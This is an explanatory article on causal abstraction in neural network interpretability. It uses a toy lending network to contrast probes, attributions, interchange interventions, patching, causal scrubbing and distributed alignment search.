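# Causal abstraction: testing which variables drive a neural network's output

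## What does it mean for a variable to drive a network's output?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system, such as a volume of gas, a brain or an electorate. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to artificial neural networks as part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. For example, a researcher might propose that a network computes an applicant's capacity to repay a loan as a step towards its answer. The researcher can then use the theory to determine which experiments on the network would count for or against the proposal.

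Researchers need such proposals because complete access to a network is not the same as understanding it. Anyone who has a network's files can recompute every multiplication that led to an output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) observes that, in this sense, the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already available. But people usually want to know things that a list of multiplications does not settle. An introduction to the subject from the Stanford AI Lab gives as examples whether a model is safe to deploy and whether it treats all groups fairly.

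### Activations, causal models and interventions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary network nobody decides in advance what any one neuron will represent.

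A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. An intervention on a variable X replaces the rule for X with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. The model then recomputes whatever depends on X, while whatever X depends on stays the same. Interventions therefore distinguish causes from variables that only predict an outcome. For example, a barometer's needle predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

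A neural network fits the definition because its activations are the variables and its weights supply the rules. It is also unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can run a network on the same input a thousand times and change one activation each time, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day.

This use of "cause" is based on interventionism, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, take from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. In a network, a variable drives the output if forcing it to a different value changes the output for at least one setting of the other variables, so it can drive the output in general but make no difference in a particular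 case.

### A toy lending network

A small constructed example makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. Nobody trained this network and no bank uses it. It has four inputs. Income a, debt b and postcode p are each 0 or 1, and group g, which stands for membership of a protected group such as a race, is −1 or +1. Three hidden neurons compute

h1 = a − b, h2 = p, h3 = g.

The network approves the loan when h1 + h2 is at least 1. The outgoing weight of h3 is zero, so its activation goes nowhere. Since g has no effect, eight cases cover every decision the network can make:

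| Income a | Debt b | h1 | Decision if p = 0 | Decision if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | approve |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | approve |

Income, debt and postcode all drive the output. Postcode makes no difference to an applicant with income and no debt, who gets the loan either way, but it determines the decision for anyone whose income and debt cancel out. Group does not drive the output, because flipping g for any applicant while keeping the other inputs fixed leaves the decision unchanged.

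Suppose an auditor looks for group inside the network with a probe, a classifier trained to read a property from activations. The probe will succeed perfectly because h3 is a copy of g, but the network doesn't use this information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed the same situation in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, with a network that adds three numbers. One hidden neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third number. A probe reads both without error, but both have outgoing weight zero, and the output depends entirely on a neuron between them.

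The approval rates can mislead as badly as the probe. Let a and b be uniform, so that all four rows of the table are equally common, and let the population be segregated, with p = 1 exactly when g = +1. The network then approves three applicants in four from one group and one in four from the other: 75% against 25%, from a network in which group has no effect. The whole gap comes through postcode, which is here a perfect proxy, an input that is not a protected attribute but carries information about one. Force p to 1 for everybody and both groups get 75%; force it to 0 and both get 25%. (Whether a lender may rely on such a proxy is a matter of law and ethics, and the arithmetic does not decide it.)

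A second network has the same three hidden neurons, but h2 has outgoing weight zero and h3 has weight ½, and the network approves when h1 + ½h3 is at least ½. Its decisions depend on group and not on postcode. In the segregated population, it makes the same decision as the first network for every applicant. Its hidden activations are also identical, so any probe trained on them gives the same result for both networks. Their decisions differ only for applicants who do not occur in the data, such as a member of group −1 with postcode 1, so one has to intervene to see the difference.

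Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the general rule using a ladder of three questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, they are whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence about one question is not enough to support a claim about the next. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the first question.

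### Present and unused in trained networks

Trained networks, like hand-built ones, can encode information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. A probe for tense nevertheless reached 82.8% accuracy on one of these networks, where guessing gives 50%. The same architecture trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data gave 82.9%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because probes for tense reached only 60% to 63%, still above chance, when the networks started from random word vectors instead.

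Activations can also drive a network's output even when probes recover little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision network to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the image patches that contained a shape with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same patches, yet copying the activations changed the answer from one to two or from two to one. An auditor who relied on probes would have chosen the final layers and missed the middle ones. The experiment covers a single small network and 20 pairs of synthetic images, so it shows that this mismatch can happen, but not how often.

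Two 2026 papers found the gap in language models as well. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, the directions from which a concept's place in a hierarchy could be read often had only a weak effect on the words that the model Qwen3 14B predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and split it into features, the simpler activation patterns that make it up. The features that aligned best with the probe were not reliably the ones that changed the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how they activate as well as by their alignment flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone. Probes are evidently of some use as a guide to where to intervene.

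The difference between encoding a variable and relying on it matters in practice to anyone concerned with discrimination. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, worry that a diagnostic network may encode a patient's race or sex and then rely on it, and they note that it remains unclear how to establish whether it does. A successful probe for race in such a network would be grounds for suspicion, but it would not show that the network relies on race. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word.

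### What attribution scores leave open

Feature attribution gives each input, or each neuron, a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Integrated gradients, a common method of this kind, compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, often all zeros. It follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the rate at which the output F responds to feature i along the way, and multiplies by the distance that feature i has travelled:

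IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this number has a causal meaning, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper, because the rates inside the integral are the effects of very small interventions. But it can still give an input the network uses the same score as one it doesn't. Suppose an applicant to the toy lending network has no income, no debt, postcode 1 and group +1. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 and the network approves. Measured on that sum, with zeros as the baseline, postcode scores 1 and the other three inputs score 0. The zero is right for group, but debt scores 0 only because this applicant's debt happens to equal the baseline. If the applicant had a debt, the sum would fall to 0 and the network would reject. A different baseline would have given debt a different score, and the analyst chooses the baseline.

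An attribution score also doesn't show what a neuron represents. The same 2021 paper describes a network that adds four numbers, with one hidden neuron for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both neurons hold 7 and receive an attribution of 7, even though they represent different sums. Geiger and colleagues argue that a single number per neuron is too little information to describe how a network computes its answer, though they do not consider this a flaw in integrated gradients.

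### When does a simple model describe a complicated one?

In the toy lending network, you can see what drives the decision from three outgoing weights. A network with millions of weights can't be read this way, and a quantity of interest may be spread across many neurons. The researcher instead starts by writing down a high-level model, which is a short causal model such as "subtract debt from income, add the postcode, compare with 1". The network itself, with its activations as variables, is the low-level model. Matching outputs don't show that the two models compute the result in the same way. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first pair or with the last. Causal abstraction was built to answer under what conditions a transparent algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the opaque details underneath, as Geiger and colleagues formulated the question in 2025.

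The same paper traces the idea back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Researchers studying causation in general developed the modern theory in the 2010s. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) asked how a scientist with masses of fine measurements could find the larger variables that matter. They put two detailed states into the same class exactly when intervening to produce either one has the same effects. They tried this on 100 simulated neurons responding to images of bars. Half of the neurons often fell into a conspicuous rhythm unrelated to the images. Ordinary clustering would have split the recordings by that rhythm, but grouping them by causal effect did not.

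*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when two causal models at different levels of detail agree. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into the simpler model must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simpler model. The paper's example of a failure is total cholesterol. Two diets can raise it by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. By the same test, income and debt in the toy lending network can be merged into a − b, because the two rows of the table where a − b is 0 contain the same decisions, but not into a + b, because the two rows where a + b is 1 contain different decisions.

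In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern objected that this definition was too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities, or a convenient pairing of the two models' interventions, could hide real differences between the models. They proposed a series of stricter definitions and expected one of them, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups and gives each high-level variable its own group. Their 2019 paper with Frederick Eberhardt, *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, deals with inexact fits.

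*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) extended this approach to neural networks. The team studied the Google language model BERT on 2,678 sentence pairs in which a single word changes and the word "not" may reverse the inference. For example, "dancing" entails "moving", but "not moving" entails "not dancing". Their high-level model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, which it reversed if "not" was present. Probes gave results consistent with BERT working this way, but the team did not consider them conclusive. They then intervened on BERT's activations, and the results matched the algorithm on large subsets of the data, though not on all of it.

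A year later Geiger, Lu and colleagues connected such experiments to Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction and turned them into a general procedure. The steps are to state a high-level model, search for the parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and test each candidate by swapping activations between inputs. They applied the procedure to a BERT model that judged inferences between more complicated sentences, and ran probes on the same locations. The probes detected the relation between the two sentences' object phrases in nearly every location they examined, but the swaps showed that this information affected the answer in only a few.

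## How is a causal explanation of a network tested?

Researchers test an explanation of a large network by running a sample of the experiments that Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction covers, because nobody can run them all. The definition has four parts, and the toy lending network is small enough to go through them by hand.

### Constructive abstraction, one step at a time

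Suppose someone proposes a high-level model that computes D = a − b, copies the postcode into a variable P, and approves the loan when D + P is at least 1. The low-level model is the network itself, including an output neuron whose activation is h1 + h2.

The first step is to assign each high-level variable its own cell, a set of low-level variables that stand for it. Here D gets h1, P gets h2, the decision gets the output neuron, and income, debt and postcode get the inputs of the same name. A cell can contain thousands of neurons, but no neuron can belong to two cells.

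The second step puts all the unmapped variables into one more cell. Here those are g and h3, which the high-level model leaves out.

In the third step, a function for each cell translates its activations into values of the corresponding high-level variable. An activation of −1, 0 or 1 in h1 becomes the same number for D. At the output, sums of −1 and 0 become "reject", and sums of 1 and 2 become "approve". The function needn't cover every conceivable activation. For example, it can omit 0.37 for h1 because no applicant produces that value.

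The cells and the value functions together make up the alignment. The fourth step requires causal consistency, which Geiger and colleagues write in their 2025 paper as

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on the network. L_i is the network under that intervention, and Solve gives the values of all the variables after recomputation. The function τ translates those values to the high level, and ω(i) is the high-level intervention that corresponds to i. This is the requirement from Rubenstein and colleagues that, for every intervention that has a translation, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

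For an applicant with no income, no debt and postcode 1, forcing h1 to −1 lowers the network's sum from 1 to 0, which translates to "reject". Translating the intervention first turns h1 = −1 into D = −1, and the high-level model then computes −1 + 1 = 0 and also rejects.

The researcher can't choose ω separately, because the way values are translated already determines which intervention in the network corresponds to which intervention in the high-level model. *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a commentary on Beckers and Halpern's paper, identifies this as the main change from Rubenstein and colleagues' more permissive definition. This change rules out the convenient pairings of interventions that Beckers and Halpern had objected to.

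However, fixed cells seem to rule out a case raised in the discussion under the same commentary. A low-level model shuffles some of its variables, and the order of the shuffle is itself a variable. A high-level model with the variables in their original order correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, but all of its variables depend on the shuffle, so they can't have separate cells. A network that kept the same quantity in different neurons for different inputs would raise a similar difficulty.

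### Three operations that shorten a model

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalization removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge treats a group of variables as one variable. Value merge treats several values of a variable as one value.

One worked example is a network with eight input neurons, 24 hidden neurons and two output neurons, with weights set by hand. It receives four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and outputs "true" if both pairs of shapes match or if neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does, and it outputs "true" if the two variables have the same value. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent the first variable, and the other four represent the second.

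To get from the network to the model, one marginalizes the 16 remaining hidden neurons, merges each group of four into one variable whose value is a list of four numbers, and then merges the lists into "true" and "false". The resulting model has far fewer connections than the network. Geiger and colleagues had already stressed in 2021 that a high-level model has the advantage that it can be sparse even when every neuron in the network feeds every neuron in the next layer.

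Value merge is easy to get wrong. In the toy lending network, merging D = −1 and D = 0 into "no money to spare" seems natural but fails for applicants in postcode 1. The network rejects them at −1 and approves them at 0, so no rule for the decision can be correct for the merged value. The merge is harmless for applicants in postcode 0, because the network rejects them at both values.

Merging too little can also mislead. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, saying that crimson made the bird peck misleadingly suggests that scarlet would not have. Likewise, citing an applicant's exact salary explains a loan decision poorly if the lender only checks whether the salary exceeds a threshold.

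### From the definition to a swap

To apply the formula directly, a researcher would need the value functions, but for a real hidden layer nobody knows in advance which lists of activations stand for "true". An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it uses a second input to supply the value.

1. Write down a high-level model that takes the same inputs as the network and gives the same kind of output.
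2. Choose an alignment, that is, a place in the network for each intermediate variable.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the chosen cell.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that cell with the recorded activations and let the later layers recompute.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Set the variable to the value it has for the source and keep the rest of the base.
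6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(b; h ← h(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s)) ]

N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's output on the base input b when its activations h are set to their values on the source input s. H(b; X ← X(s)) is the high-level model's output on b when its variable X is set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

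For example, Geiger and colleagues (2021) consider a network that adds three numbers, and hypothesize that it starts by adding the first two. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. If a location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the swap should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a location that held the sum of the last two numbers would also produce 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. If the source is 4, 5, 7 instead, the first location would still produce 12, while the second would produce 13. Because a single successful swap can fit more than one explanation, researchers need to test many different pairs.

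When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the two models' outputs agree. The test adds to a comparison of outputs only when the inputs differ. The hand-built network for comparing shapes has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

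IIA is still a weaker requirement than the formula for causal consistency, because it compares only the outputs after an intervention, while the formula compares every high-level variable. A successful swap also doesn't provide a map from activations to high-level values. *PLOT* (2026) notes that the researcher specifies something different, namely which parts of the network to change and how.

Researchers still use the measure in this form. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to one of Meta's Llama language models and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle.

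### All 64 swaps in the toy lending network

A simpler hypothesis about the toy lending network is that only a − b matters. The high-level model computes D = a − b and approves when D is at least 1. The alignment pairs D with h1. The eight kinds of applicant give 64 ways to choose a base and a source.

In this swap, the network and the high-level model agree. The base applicant has no income, a debt and postcode 0, so h1 is −1, h2 is 0 and the network rejects. The source applicant has income, no debt and postcode 1, so h1 is 1. Copying that 1 into the base run gives a sum of 1 + 0 = 1, and the network approves. The high-level model also approves when D changes from −1 to 1.

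The next swap fails the test. The base applicant has income, no debt and postcode 1, so h1 and h2 are both 1 and the network approves. The source applicant has no income, no debt and postcode 0, so h1 is 0. Swapping in the source's h1 makes the sum 0 + 1 = 1, and the network still approves, but the high-level model now has D = 0 and rejects.

The result depends only on the source's a − b and the base's postcode, so six rows cover all the pairs:

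| a − b in the source | Postcode in the base | Sum after the swap | Network | High-level model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | reject | reject | 8 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | reject | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | approve | approve | 8 |

The outputs agree on 48 of 64 swaps, so IIA is 75%. In all 16 failures, the base applicant lives in postcode 1 and the source applicant's income and debt cancel out, which strongly suggests that the hypothesis leaves out the postcode. If we add the postcode as a second variable P, pair it with h2 and approve when D + P is at least 1, the outputs agree on all 64 swaps of h1, all 64 swaps of h2, and all 512 combinations in which h1 comes from one source and h2 from another.

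The alignment matters as much as the high-level model. Suppose a researcher has the correct two-variable model but pairs D with h3, a neuron that has no effect on the decision. The network and the model still agree on 40 of 64 swaps, because those swaps shouldn't change the decision. They never agree on the 24 swaps that should change it. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues call input pairs whose swaps should change the decision "impactful", and they require at least one such pair before counting a result as evidence that a network uses a variable.

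### Which inputs go into the test

Suppose the auditor's data contain nobody who has a − b = 0 and lives in postcode 1. The hypothesis that only a − b matters then predicts the right decision for all six remaining kinds of applicant. An auditor who only compared outputs would conclude that the postcode does not affect the decision.

Swaps reveal the mistake even in this sample. Of the 36 pairs that the six applicants can form, four give failing swaps, including the one described above. The high-level model is right about both applicants in that swap separately. But copying h1 from one run into the other creates a combination of activations that no applicant in the sample has, and the model is wrong about that combination.

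The swaps miss the error only if no source with a − b = 0 is paired with a base with postcode 1. This would happen if every applicant in the data lived in postcode 0, as with a lender that has only operated in one neighbourhood. All 16 possible swaps would then agree. The swaps would also miss the error if the sample contained nobody whose income equals their debt.

Less extreme samples also change the score, but they don't hide the error completely. If only one base in ten comes from postcode 1 and the sources stay the same, IIA rises from 75% to 95%, even though the network and the hypothesis haven't changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore treats IIA as an average over stated populations of inputs and interventions, so changing either population changes the claim.

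The number of swaps matters too, because researchers can rarely try every pair. Asiaee gives a standard bound for a number of swaps n that the researcher fixes in advance: the measured average lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By this bound, a researcher needs about 4,600 swaps to estimate an IIA to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee notes that researchers often watch results as they come in, and offers confidence intervals that stay valid when they do. The method also lets a researcher test more of the swaps that are likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population. In Asiaee's experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on the small language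 model GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

### The 2021 study of natural language inference

Geiger and colleagues set out this procedure and, in the same study, applied it to a difficult language task. The network receives two sentences and must classify the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. Each sentence is generated from a template that puts a word such as "every", "some" or "no" before both the subject and the object, and can include adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

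An algorithm assigns the correct answers by working up a tree. It compares the two subject nouns, the two verbs and so on, then combines the results into relations between phrases, and then into the relation between the two sentences. The algorithm was therefore an obvious candidate for how a successful network might solve the task.

The team trained two networks on 500,000 examples from the hardest version of the dataset, where the training examples contain only the minimum that a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest. One network was BERT, which had already been trained on large amounts of general text. The other was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, and it started from random weights. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right. On new examples, BERT got 88.5% right and the LSTM got 46.3%. Without its earlier training on general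 text, BERT got only about 49%.

They tested the tree one variable at a time. Each candidate model computed the answer from a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases ("odd idea" and "idea", for example), and the remaining words. For each candidate, they tried dozens of locations in BERT. At every location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs of them as swaps. With 14 variables and 11 layers, this came to 154 sets of experiments, each taking a little over an hour.

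The study predates IIA, which the team proposed in 2022. It reports instead the largest group of examples within which every swap agrees, in both directions, with at least one swap that should change the answer. Within such a group, the candidate model describes the network without exception. These are some of the results, as percentages of the 1,000 examples:

| Intermediate variable | BERT | LSTM |
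|---|---|---|
| Relation between the object phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Relation between the object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Relation between the subject adjectives | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Relation between the subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The best result, 383 examples, came from BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence. On those examples, this is where BERT computes the relation between the object phrases, which it uses to reach its answer.

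The 38.3% figure is the share of examples in the largest group without a failed swap, a much stricter measure than IIA, which is the share of all swaps that succeed. In the toy lending network, the hypothesis that only a − b matters agrees with the network on 75% of swaps, but the largest group without a failure has four of the eight applicants (everybody in postcode 0, for example). Even so, most of BERT's correct answers lie outside the group of 383, and the study doesn't establish how BERT arrived at those.

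The team also tried some twenty variants of this variable, which dropped one or two of the four words in the object phrases or added a word from elsewhere. None did better than the original, and several did far worse, down to 8.8%. But the variant that added the first sentence's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples short of the original. So there is good evidence that BERT combines roughly these words at that location, but much weaker evidence about exactly which ones.

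The team also chose the best location for each variable using the same 1,000 examples on which they report the result, which inflates the results. That can hardly explain the gap between the two networks, because they chose the LSTM's locations the same way, though from fewer layers, and its result never exceeded 2.5%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of looking for the inputs on which an explanation holds. It uses swaps between pairs of inputs to divide the input space into a region that a hypothesis explains well and a region that it doesn't, which helps to diagnose an imperfect score.

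### How patching, mediation and scrubbing relate to the test

Interchange interventions have several other names. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from a clean run, in which the network shows a behaviour of interest, into a corrupted run, in which it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but some researchers also use "patching" for other edits, such as setting activations to zero.

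The practical difference is that a patching experiment usually has no high-level model to compare with. The researcher reports how much of the clean behaviour comes back. Asiaee gives the usual formula, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

In the toy lending network, we can use the sum h1 + h2 as the score. The clean applicant has income, no debt and postcode 1, which gives a sum of 2. The corrupted applicant has no income, a debt and postcode 0, which gives a sum of −1. Patching h1 raises the sum from −1 to 1, which recovers two thirds of the gap. Patching h2 recovers one third, and patching h3 recovers nothing. An auditor learns that h1 matters more than h2 for this pair, but not whether h1 carries income, debt or the difference between them. To find out, the auditor would need rival hypotheses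 that predict different results for some swap.

In ablation, researchers remove a component instead of giving it a value from another input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and interchange interventions as a test of whether it is sufficient. A component can be sufficient in one case without being necessary in another. If an applicant has income, no debt and postcode 1, setting h2 to zero doesn't change the approval, so h2 isn't necessary there. But copying h2 = 1 into the run of an applicant with no income, no debt and postcode 0 changes a rejection to an approval, so it is sufficient there. Geiger and colleagues add that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

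Causal mediation analysis separates the effect of a change in the input into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that takes other routes. Suppose an applicant with neither income nor debt moves from postcode 0 to postcode 1. The sum rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. If the network is run again with postcode 1 but h2 is returned to its old value, the sum drops back to 0, so the whole effect passes through h2. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a small case of causal abstraction, with a high-level model of three variables in a chain: the input, the component and the output. In that model, no arrow bypasses the component, so the component has to carry the entire effect. Path patching is a finer version of this kind of experiment, in which the researcher changes what one component passes to another and can leave its other connections alone.

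Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, differs more from the swap test. In the swap test, researchers make changes that should often alter the output, and they check whether it changes as the high-level model predicts. In causal scrubbing, they make only changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. If h1 carries D according to the explanation, they may replace h1 only with its value for another applicant with the same D. They replace any component that is irrelevant according to the explanation with its value for a randomly chosen applicant. Then they measure how much of the network's performance remains.

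For the hypothesis that only a − b matters, this means giving each applicant a random postcode at h2. Applicants whose income and debt cancel out then get the opposite decision half of the time, and everyone else gets the same decision as before. The scrubbed network agrees with the original 75% of the time, the same figure as the IIA. But the overall approval rate stays at 50% because there are as many new approvals as new rejections, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss the changed decisions.

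Scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select the sources and never intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't establish any correspondence between interventions at the two levels. Scrubbing can also pass an empty explanation, such as one in which every component carries the complete input. Only an identical input then qualifies as a source, so the replacements change nothing.

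## How are variables found that are spread across many neurons?

Every swap so far has copied the activations of whole neurons. This works in the toy lending network because h1 holds only a − b. Training doesn't require an ordinary network to keep each variable in its own neuron, because later layers can recover a quantity from any weighted combination of neurons. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may carry parts of several variables. In 1986, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described such distributed representations as patterns across a group of units.

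### The toy lending network, turned by 45 degrees

Suppose we replace the first two hidden neurons of the toy lending network with

n1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 and n2 = (h2 − h1)/√2

and approve when √2 × n1 is at least 1. Since √2 × n1 equals h1 + h2, every applicant gets the same decision as before. The layer also contains the same information, because (n1 − n2)/√2 is h1 and (n1 + n2)/√2 is h2. But no single neuron now holds a − b.

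The correct high-level model still has two variables, D = a − b and the postcode P, and approves when D + P is at least 1. Testing D with different swaps gives these results:

| What the swap copies from the source | Swaps that agree, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| n1 | 48 |
| n2 | 40 |
| Both neurons | 48 |
| The direction (n1 − n2)/√2 | 64 |

Copying n1 carries over the source's whole decision, postcode included, so it fails in the 16 pairs where the source's income and debt cancel out and the two applicants live in different postcodes. n2 has no connection to the output, so copying it changes nothing and scores 40, the same as h3 for that variable. An auditor who tested one neuron at a time would reject a hypothesis that is exactly right.

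The last row needs a different kind of swap, along the direction (n1 − n2)/√2. Suppose the base applicant has income, no debt and postcode 1, so n1 is 1.41 and n2 is 0. The source applicant has no income, no debt and postcode 0, so both neurons are 0. Along this direction, the base is at 1 and the source is at 0. We move the base by −1 along it without changing the perpendicular direction, which brings both n1 and n2 to 0.71. The sum √2 × n1 is now 1, so the network's output is approval. The high-level model gives the same output, because D is 0 and P is still 1. Copying n1 alone would have made the sum 0 and the output a rejection.

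This swap depends on n2, even though n2 never reaches the output. Without n2, we can't tell how much of n1 came from income and debt and how much from the postcode.

With two neurons, a little algebra finds the right direction. A layer with hundreds of neurons has infinitely many directions to choose from, and even searching only through groups of whole neurons takes too long. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 19 years, and proposes learning the directions instead.

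### Distributed alignment search

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), turns the swap test into a training objective:

1. Freeze the network and the high-level model. Neither changes during the search.
2. Choose a layer and a number k, the size of the subspace that will stand for the variable. In a language model, also choose a position in the text.
3. Start from a random orthogonal matrix R. Its columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, so multiplying by R turns an activation vector without stretching it. The first k columns, written R_k, are the candidate subspace.
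4. Draw a base and a source, make the usual swap in the high-level model, and record its output y.
5. Run the network on both inputs. In the base run, replace the layer's activations h_b with h_new, where h_s are the activations for the source, and let the later layers recompute:

 h_new = h_b + R_k (R_kᵀ h_s − R_kᵀ h_b)

6. Calculate the loss, adjust R by gradient descent to reduce it, and repeat with new pairs.
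7. Freeze R as well and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

In the swap formula, R_kᵀ h gives the components of h along the k directions. The bracketed term is therefore the difference between source and base within the subspace, and multiplying by R_k converts that difference into changes to individual neurons. The part of the base vector perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. In the rotated lending network, k is 1 and R_k is the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives the swap worked out above.

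The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the high-level model's prediction. For n pairs, it is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y | h_new)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer after the swap. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Gradient descent needs these probabilities, because a bare "approve" or "reject" usually stays the same when R changes slightly and so doesn't show which way to turn.

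The search doesn't choose k, so researchers try several values. If k is too small, the swap leaves part of the variable as it was in the base run. If k is too large, the swap also copies other variables. In the rotated lending network, for example, k = 2 copies both neurons and the score falls to 48. A high-level model with two variables needs two subspaces at right angles, each with its own source. For such models, Geiger and colleagues trained on a random mixture of swaps of one variable and of both.

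A full matrix for a layer of 512 neurons contains 262,144 numbers, but a subspace of two directions needs only 1,024, so researchers working on larger models often learn only R_k. The last step matters because even a search over a thousand numbers can fit accidental patterns in its training pairs.

### Why the theory allows a swap along a direction

These swaps seem to violate the definition of constructive abstraction, since its cells can't overlap and here a − b and the postcode share both neurons. Geiger and colleagues (2025) solve this by applying what they call a bijective translation before the alignment.

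A bijective function τ pairs every setting of the old variables with exactly one setting of some new variables, so one can always translate back without loss. If F stands for the network's rules, the rules of the translated network are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

To compute with the new variables, one translates their values back into activations, applies the network's own rules, and translates the result forwards again. Geiger and colleagues prove that a network and its bijective translation are always causally consistent. Forcing a new variable to a value corresponds to a specific edit of the original network, in which the layer is computed as usual and translated, one coordinate is overwritten, and the result is translated back.

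A swap along (n1 − n2)/√2 changes only the part of n1 that comes from income and debt, so n1 still depends on the base applicant's postcode. An ordinary intervention on n1 would instead replace its whole rule with a constant. In the translated network, the same swap is an ordinary intervention on a single variable, so the definition of constructive abstraction applies unchanged. The translation keeps every detail of the original network, and the abstraction that follows discards the details the explanation doesn't need.

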